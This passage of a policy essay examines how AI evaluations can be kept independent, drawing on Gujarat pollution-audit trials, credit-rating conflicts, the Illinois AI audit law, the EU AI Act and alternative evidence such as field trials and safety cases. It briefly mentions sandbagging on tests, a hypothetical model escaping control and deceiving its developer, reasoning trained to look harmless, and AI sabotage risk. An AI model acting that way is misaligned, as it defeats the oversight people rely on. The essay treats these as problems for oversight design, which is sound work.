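PeerBench's question review also has a weakness. At least three reviewers rate each question, and a reviewer's reputation depends on how closely their ratings follow the consensus. Because reviewers can see earlier ratings, the safest way to build a good reputation may be to copy them, even if the first reviewer missed a mistake. Hiding the ratings until everyone had finished would reduce this temptation.

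Supervised exams also cost money, because they need secure computers, staff and a steady supply of questions. Wohnig and colleagues suggest paying for them with modest submission fees and public funds. How well these exams protect against gaming depends partly on who runs them.

Each remedy hinders some kinds of gaming and leaves others possible:

| Remedy | What it makes harder | Main cost | What it leaves open |
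|---|---|---|---|
| Secret questions | Training on the questions | Errors stay hidden longer | Leaks during test runs |
| Regular new questions | Using leaked questions | Constant writing | Practice in the same format |
| Questions that defeat current models | Reaching the top of the scale | Faulty examples pile up | Progress may stall |
| The Ladder | Tuning to the leaderboard | Small real gains stay hidden | Public tests and extra accounts |
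| Mean win rate | Winning by training on a few tasks | Weak models can change the order | Gaming by models already near the top |
| Item response theory | Hiding odd patterns of answers | Many models must answer each question | Questions that every model has seen |
| Comparison with similar tests | Preparing for one famous test | Running several tests | Preparing for all of them |
| Audit trails and supervised exams | Flattering conditions and hidden attempts | Staff and secure computers | Training on the test task |

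## Can outside auditors and law keep evaluation independent?

Secret questions, full records and supervised exams only help if someone outside the company manages them. If the developer chooses and pays that person, it may regain the control it gave up. AI auditing is too new to show how often this happens, but other industries have relied on paid auditors for decades, and economists have tested what changes those auditors' behaviour.

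### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to have an outside audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, took readings and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules included safeguards against this conflict of interest. Auditors needed technical qualifications and new certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

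These safeguards did not prevent widespread false reporting. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of audits wrongly reported a reading below the legal limit. Plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. The same team's report for the trial's funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), estimates that a thorough audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. Several of the most reputable auditors had scaled back or closed their auditing businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

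In 2009 and 2010 the researchers and the regulator tried out new rules on about half of 473 plants, chosen at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the audit visits.
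- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate third of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate third 35,000.

The readings for soot and dust in chimney gas show what changed. This table gives the share that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit:

| | Auditors' readings | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

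Under the old rules, auditors reported a cluster of plants just inside the limit, much as English ambulance services reported a cluster of calls just under eight minutes. The new rules shrank the cluster but did not eliminate it. Across all pollutants, they made a false pass 80% less likely. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

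The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator. The extra auditing and rechecking cost about $580 per plant per year. Duflo and colleagues valued the cleaner air and water at roughly $7,275 per plant, but they took the prices from pollution charges in China and Colombia and could not rule out that the reform brought no net benefit.

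All the changes came as one package, so the trial cannot show which of them did the work. They probably reinforced each other. Suppose that a false pass is worth B to an auditor in future business, that a recheck catches it with probability p, and that the auditor then loses L. Lying does not pay if

p × L > B

With a one-in-five chance of a recheck, the loss has to be more than five times the gain to deter a false report. Random assignment reduces the gain, because a plant can no longer rehire a friendly auditor, so a modest penalty is enough. Duflo and colleagues make the same argument in words, and they have some non-experimental evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped on its own.

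The researchers also ran a less well-known second experiment, in which the regulator's own inspectors visited some plants 3.1 times a year and others 1.4 times. The inspectors cited more violations and threatened more closures at the plants they visited more often, but costly penalties hardly increased, and pollution did not fall significantly. The analysis was preliminary, and its estimate (a fall of 0.10 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.08) does not rule out a modest real effect. Still, it suggests that testing AI models more often will not be enough, because a company has little reason to change if a bad result leads only to a letter.

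### Borrowers who pay for their own credit ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings, but Moody's began charging the issuers of bonds in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings before and after S&P switched. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared, and they rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating. The average increase was small, about a fifth of a rating category.

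*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a more favourable explanation for this increase. It found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to those paid by investors. A company may tell an agency it has hired things that the public does not know. If so, some of S&P's higher ratings reflected better information, although this does not rule out favouritism. AI evaluators face the same difficulty, since developers will probably show more to evaluators they have hired than to outsiders.

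Newer evidence makes favouritism by rating agencies hard to dismiss. Some loans carry an interest rate that depends on the borrower's credit rating. Under one such arrangement from 2005, a downgrade from A to A-minus could have cost Disney about $225,000 a year. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) found that when a downgrade would cost the client one standard deviation more, it was 0.67 percentage points less likely in any quarter, about 25% below the average rate. The effect held within the same loan over time and was stronger for potentially more profitable clients.

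The two largest rating agencies had meanwhile settled with the US government over inflated ratings from before the 2008 financial crisis and promised to do better. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the settlements changed this behaviour. Reputation and the threat of lawsuits were evidently not enough to stop it, at least in this market.

The least informed people lost the most. Banks that made such loans charged more interest when a downgrade would be costly, which suggests they partly allowed for the bias. They also resold these loans sooner and more often, and the later buyers, such as mutual funds, demanded less compensation. This fits the earlier guess that people who see a benchmark score in a headline discount it less than people who work with benchmarks do.

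Charging someone other than the rated company does not remove the conflict of interest. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that investors' own preferences can bias the ratings they pay for, although a more sophisticated group of investors reduces the bias. Baghai and Becker (2017), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, found that agencies in India gave higher ratings to issuers that also bought other services from them. The Arena and Gray Swan, which sell evaluations to developers they rank, face a similar conflict.

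The US Congress tried to take the choice of credit rating agency away from issuers. The law, as it stands in the *2020 US Code* (2020), required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to set up an assignment system for securities built from pools of loans, but let the SEC decide what was necessary or appropriate. The SEC's staff studied the idea in a *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012). According to the law firm Orrick, the staff compared an assignment system with two alternatives and recommended a roundtable as the next step. Herpfer and Maturana still describe a market in which the rated company pays. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

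### Illinois from 2028

For an AI audit, these studies suggest looking at who assigns the auditor, who pays, whether anyone rechecks the work, how much the auditor can see and who can read the report. The evidence is uneven. The Gujarat trial supports combined changes to assignment, payment and rechecks. The case for giving auditors more access rests mostly on one reading of the credit ratings data, and the case for publishing the report on the finding that well-informed investors restrain bias.

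Illinois has gone furthest among American states. On 6 July 2026 its governor signed SB 315, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that it goes beyond the laws of California and New York by requiring an independent audit every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this duty from 1 January 2028 to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Here is how it compares with Gujarat:

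| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, trial rules | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| Limits on the fee | None to speak of | Fixed, later tied to accuracy | May not depend on the result |
| Rechecks of the auditor | Hardly any | 20% of visits | None required |
| Who receives the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The developer in full, the state and the public with redactions |

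Illinois resembles the system that failed on the first two points. It does bar the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids fees that depend on the findings. But a developer can still drop an auditor after a critical report and hire a more lenient one the next year. Gujarat's old rules made plants change auditors after three years, but Illinois has no such requirement. It is also unclear whether "financial interest" would cover an auditor that sells the same developer other services.

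Auditors could depend more on each client in AI than they did in Gujarat. An audit team there could take on 15 plants, so losing one meant losing about 7% of its work. Few companies are large enough to fall under the Illinois law, and an auditor with four of them as clients would lose a quarter of its business if one left.

There are still reasons to expect better results. The lead auditor must sign a report that describes the method and any conflicts of interest, and competitors or journalists can check the published version for flaws. Duflo and colleagues suspected that the large, mostly non-profit institutions that audited Gujarat's biggest plants cared more about their reputations than the small private firms in the trial did. A well-known AI evaluator might have the same concern. But credit rating agencies also had famous names to protect, and they still favoured clients.

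One of the law's stronger points is the access it gives the auditor, who can see everything reasonably necessary, including the full versions of documents that the developer has published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material at the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect trade secrets and security, but they make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

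The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why. The state can also request the report, but the law lets the developer make the same redactions in that copy. An official who suspects that a company has cut an embarrassing passage may therefore have difficulty checking.

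The most important limit is the audit's scope. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks and assesses the developer's internal controls. Under that section, a developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, as Anthropic does in its policy, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it faithfully. The auditor does not have to test the model, although the framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

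If a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so the publicity may matter more than the penalty.

Illinois could borrow more from Gujarat without replacing its law. The law already makes large developers pay fees to a state agency to help cover the cost of administering it. The same agency could collect developers' payments for audits, assign the auditors, and hire a second team to redo part of each audit. That team could rerun tests on the same version of a model or reread a random sample of its records. It could not recheck everything this way, because two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a company's safeguards were adequate, whereas two engineers measuring pollution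 from the same chimney should get about the same number.

### California and Europe

California's SB 813, as drafted in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself in some lawsuits. Under another California bill, AB 1405, auditors would have to enrol with a state agency that would also take complaints about their conduct.

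A register would help expose bad auditors, a problem the Illinois law does little to address. The certificates are riskier because legal protection makes a pass more valuable, and if developers can choose among certifiers, the most lenient one may attract the most business. Herpfer and Maturana cite a theoretical study by Opp, Opp and Harris in which ratings become inflated because regulators rely on them. But companies have little reason to seek a certificate that brings them no benefit, so SB 813 addressed a real problem.

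The European Union gives the regulator a larger role. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts whom the developer does not choose. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

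However, this is a power to investigate, not a yearly inspection. The Commission uses it when the company's own information is insufficient or when it wants to look into a serious risk. In practice, the independence of the evaluations will depend on whether the Commission can find experts who do not also work for the developers, and on how often it uses the power.

The AI Act gives benchmarks an official role. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, who work at the Commission's research centre but write in their own names, list the relevant articles in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). Benchmarks are part of the accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, and they help determine whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and so counts as a systemic risk. A board of national representatives and a panel of scientists are supposed to help develop these benchmarks.

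That second use reverses a developer's usual incentive to score high, because a high score can bring extra duties. Eriksson and colleagues mention research on "sandbagging", in which developers make a model do worse on a test than it could. The AI Act has a partial safeguard, because it also presumes high-impact capabilities in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The amount of computing is a crude measure of danger, but a developer cannot lower it by having the model give wrong answers.

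A voluntary code of practice fills in the details for developers of the most capable models. Two drafts seen by Eriksson and colleagues named benchmarks as an example of the best available evaluations. The final version, from July 2025, lists them alongside other methods, such as adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. It also commits signatories to bringing in independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that search for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The signatory still chooses the evaluator. The second exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are so scarce, but a company could exploit it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

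### Promises without a law

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company that dislikes its auditor's findings can therefore ignore the accord without breaking any law, though doing so might hurt its reputation.

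Two of the signatories had already made a more unusual promise, to use embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see a problem while a model was still in training, instead of testing the finished product for a few days.

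Embedded evaluators would also see their hosts every day. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more hopeful, because auditors there changed their reports when their incentives changed. Embedded evaluators would be better placed to stay impartial if a third party paid their salaries and moved them between companies every year or so.

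The right to publish matters at least as much as access, because a company could give evaluators excellent access and still stop them from reporting what they found. OpenAI's agreement with METR let the company block conclusions that depended on its non-public information. Most of what an embedded evaluator learned would be non-public, so the same term would let a company block most of the evaluator's conclusions. One remedy would be to let evaluators publish a general warning without the company's approval and have a regulator settle disputes about the confidential details.

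### The case against relying on audits

Some critics think audits are the wrong remedy, even with better auditors. In *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued that audits narrow accountability to faults a technical evaluation can find. It also argued that audits can strengthen large companies by making them look accountable while lawmakers pay less attention to structural measures, such as limits on what the companies may do. Branford and Kraft similarly argue that benchmarks turn a limited technical performance into public evidence of "safety". An auditor's approval could make that evidence more persuasive even though it would still cover only the same limited performance.

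The Illinois law gives this argument some support. It covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It does not cover a model that gives thousands of patients slightly worse advice, or one that works badly in Bengali. A company could pass every audit and still do a lot of these other kinds of harm, and a customer told only that it had "passed an independent safety audit" would not know that.

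Without outside tests, the public has only the company's word, but a bad audit can be worse than the company's word if people trust it more. In Gujarat, the regulator considered the audit reports useless and barely used them, so the old system mostly wasted money and the chance to find polluters. Credit ratings did more damage because some buyers believed them.

The trial also shows that a corrupt audit system can be repaired, and that factories pollute less when it is. This is good evidence that audits can do more than lend approval. The complaint about scope remains, because even an honest pollution audit measures only a fixed list of pollutants. It does not cover wages or whether the factory should be there, which need other laws. A legislature can still pass those laws after passing an audit law, although the audit law may reduce the pressure to do so.

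Researchers could easily test part of this disagreement by describing the same AI product to two groups of buyers and telling only one group that it had passed a narrow safety audit. They would then ask both groups how far they would trust the product with tasks the audit did not cover. If the answers were the same, there would be less reason to worry that buyers mistake a narrow audit for broader approval.

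### Evidence other than scores

Audits and laws can use evidence other than benchmark scores, including evidence that shows how a system behaves in use or why a company believes it is safe. Companies can distort this evidence too.

A field trial measures what happens when people use a system in their own work. In 2025 METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers did in their own projects. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Neither a coding benchmark nor a survey could have revealed the slowdown. The trial was small and tested tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to current tools, but the same method would still work for testing them.

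A developer that pays for such a trial could choose the most enthusiastic customers, give them extra training, or run five trials and publish the best, which is the same trick as testing 27 private models on the Arena. Registering each trial publicly before it begins lets outsiders see which ones went unpublished. Having someone other than the developer choose the participants would also help.

Incident reports show failures that nobody thought to test for. The Illinois law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. If a model escaped its developer's control and broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage, the developer would usually have to report it only if the model had used deception to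 get around the developer's controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Companies can also keep the number of reports down by looking less hard for incidents, because the 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. Comparing companies by their incident counts would therefore reward poor monitoring, since a company that monitors well may appear more dangerous than a careless one. The law partly counters this by protecting employees who report dangers, but only those whose job involves managing the risk of such incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

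Expert reviewers can read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, to find out how it got its score, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. They may also notice that the model misunderstood the task or reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. But a developer may choose which transcripts the reviewers see. It could also train a model until its written reasoning looks harmless, whether or not its behaviour has improved. Reviewers should therefore draw their own random sample and compare the model's written reasoning with its actions. As in Gujarat, a second reviewer could recheck a fifth of their judgements.

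A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long used them for systems such as nuclear plants. In 2025, Anthropic published something close to one, a pilot report arguing that there was a very low but not zero risk of its models sabotaging people's work in ways that led to catastrophe. METR reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion but disagreed with some of its arguments. A safety case can include benchmark scores, but its author has to explain why they matter, so readers can challenge weak assumptions directly.

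The company may start from the conclusion it needs and collect arguments until the document looks convincing. A 200-page case can hide a doubtful assumption from most readers. A regulator could pay a second team, with the same access to the evidence, to write the best case against releasing the model, and then publish both cases. The company would have to answer the strongest objections before the release, and buyers could see whether it had.
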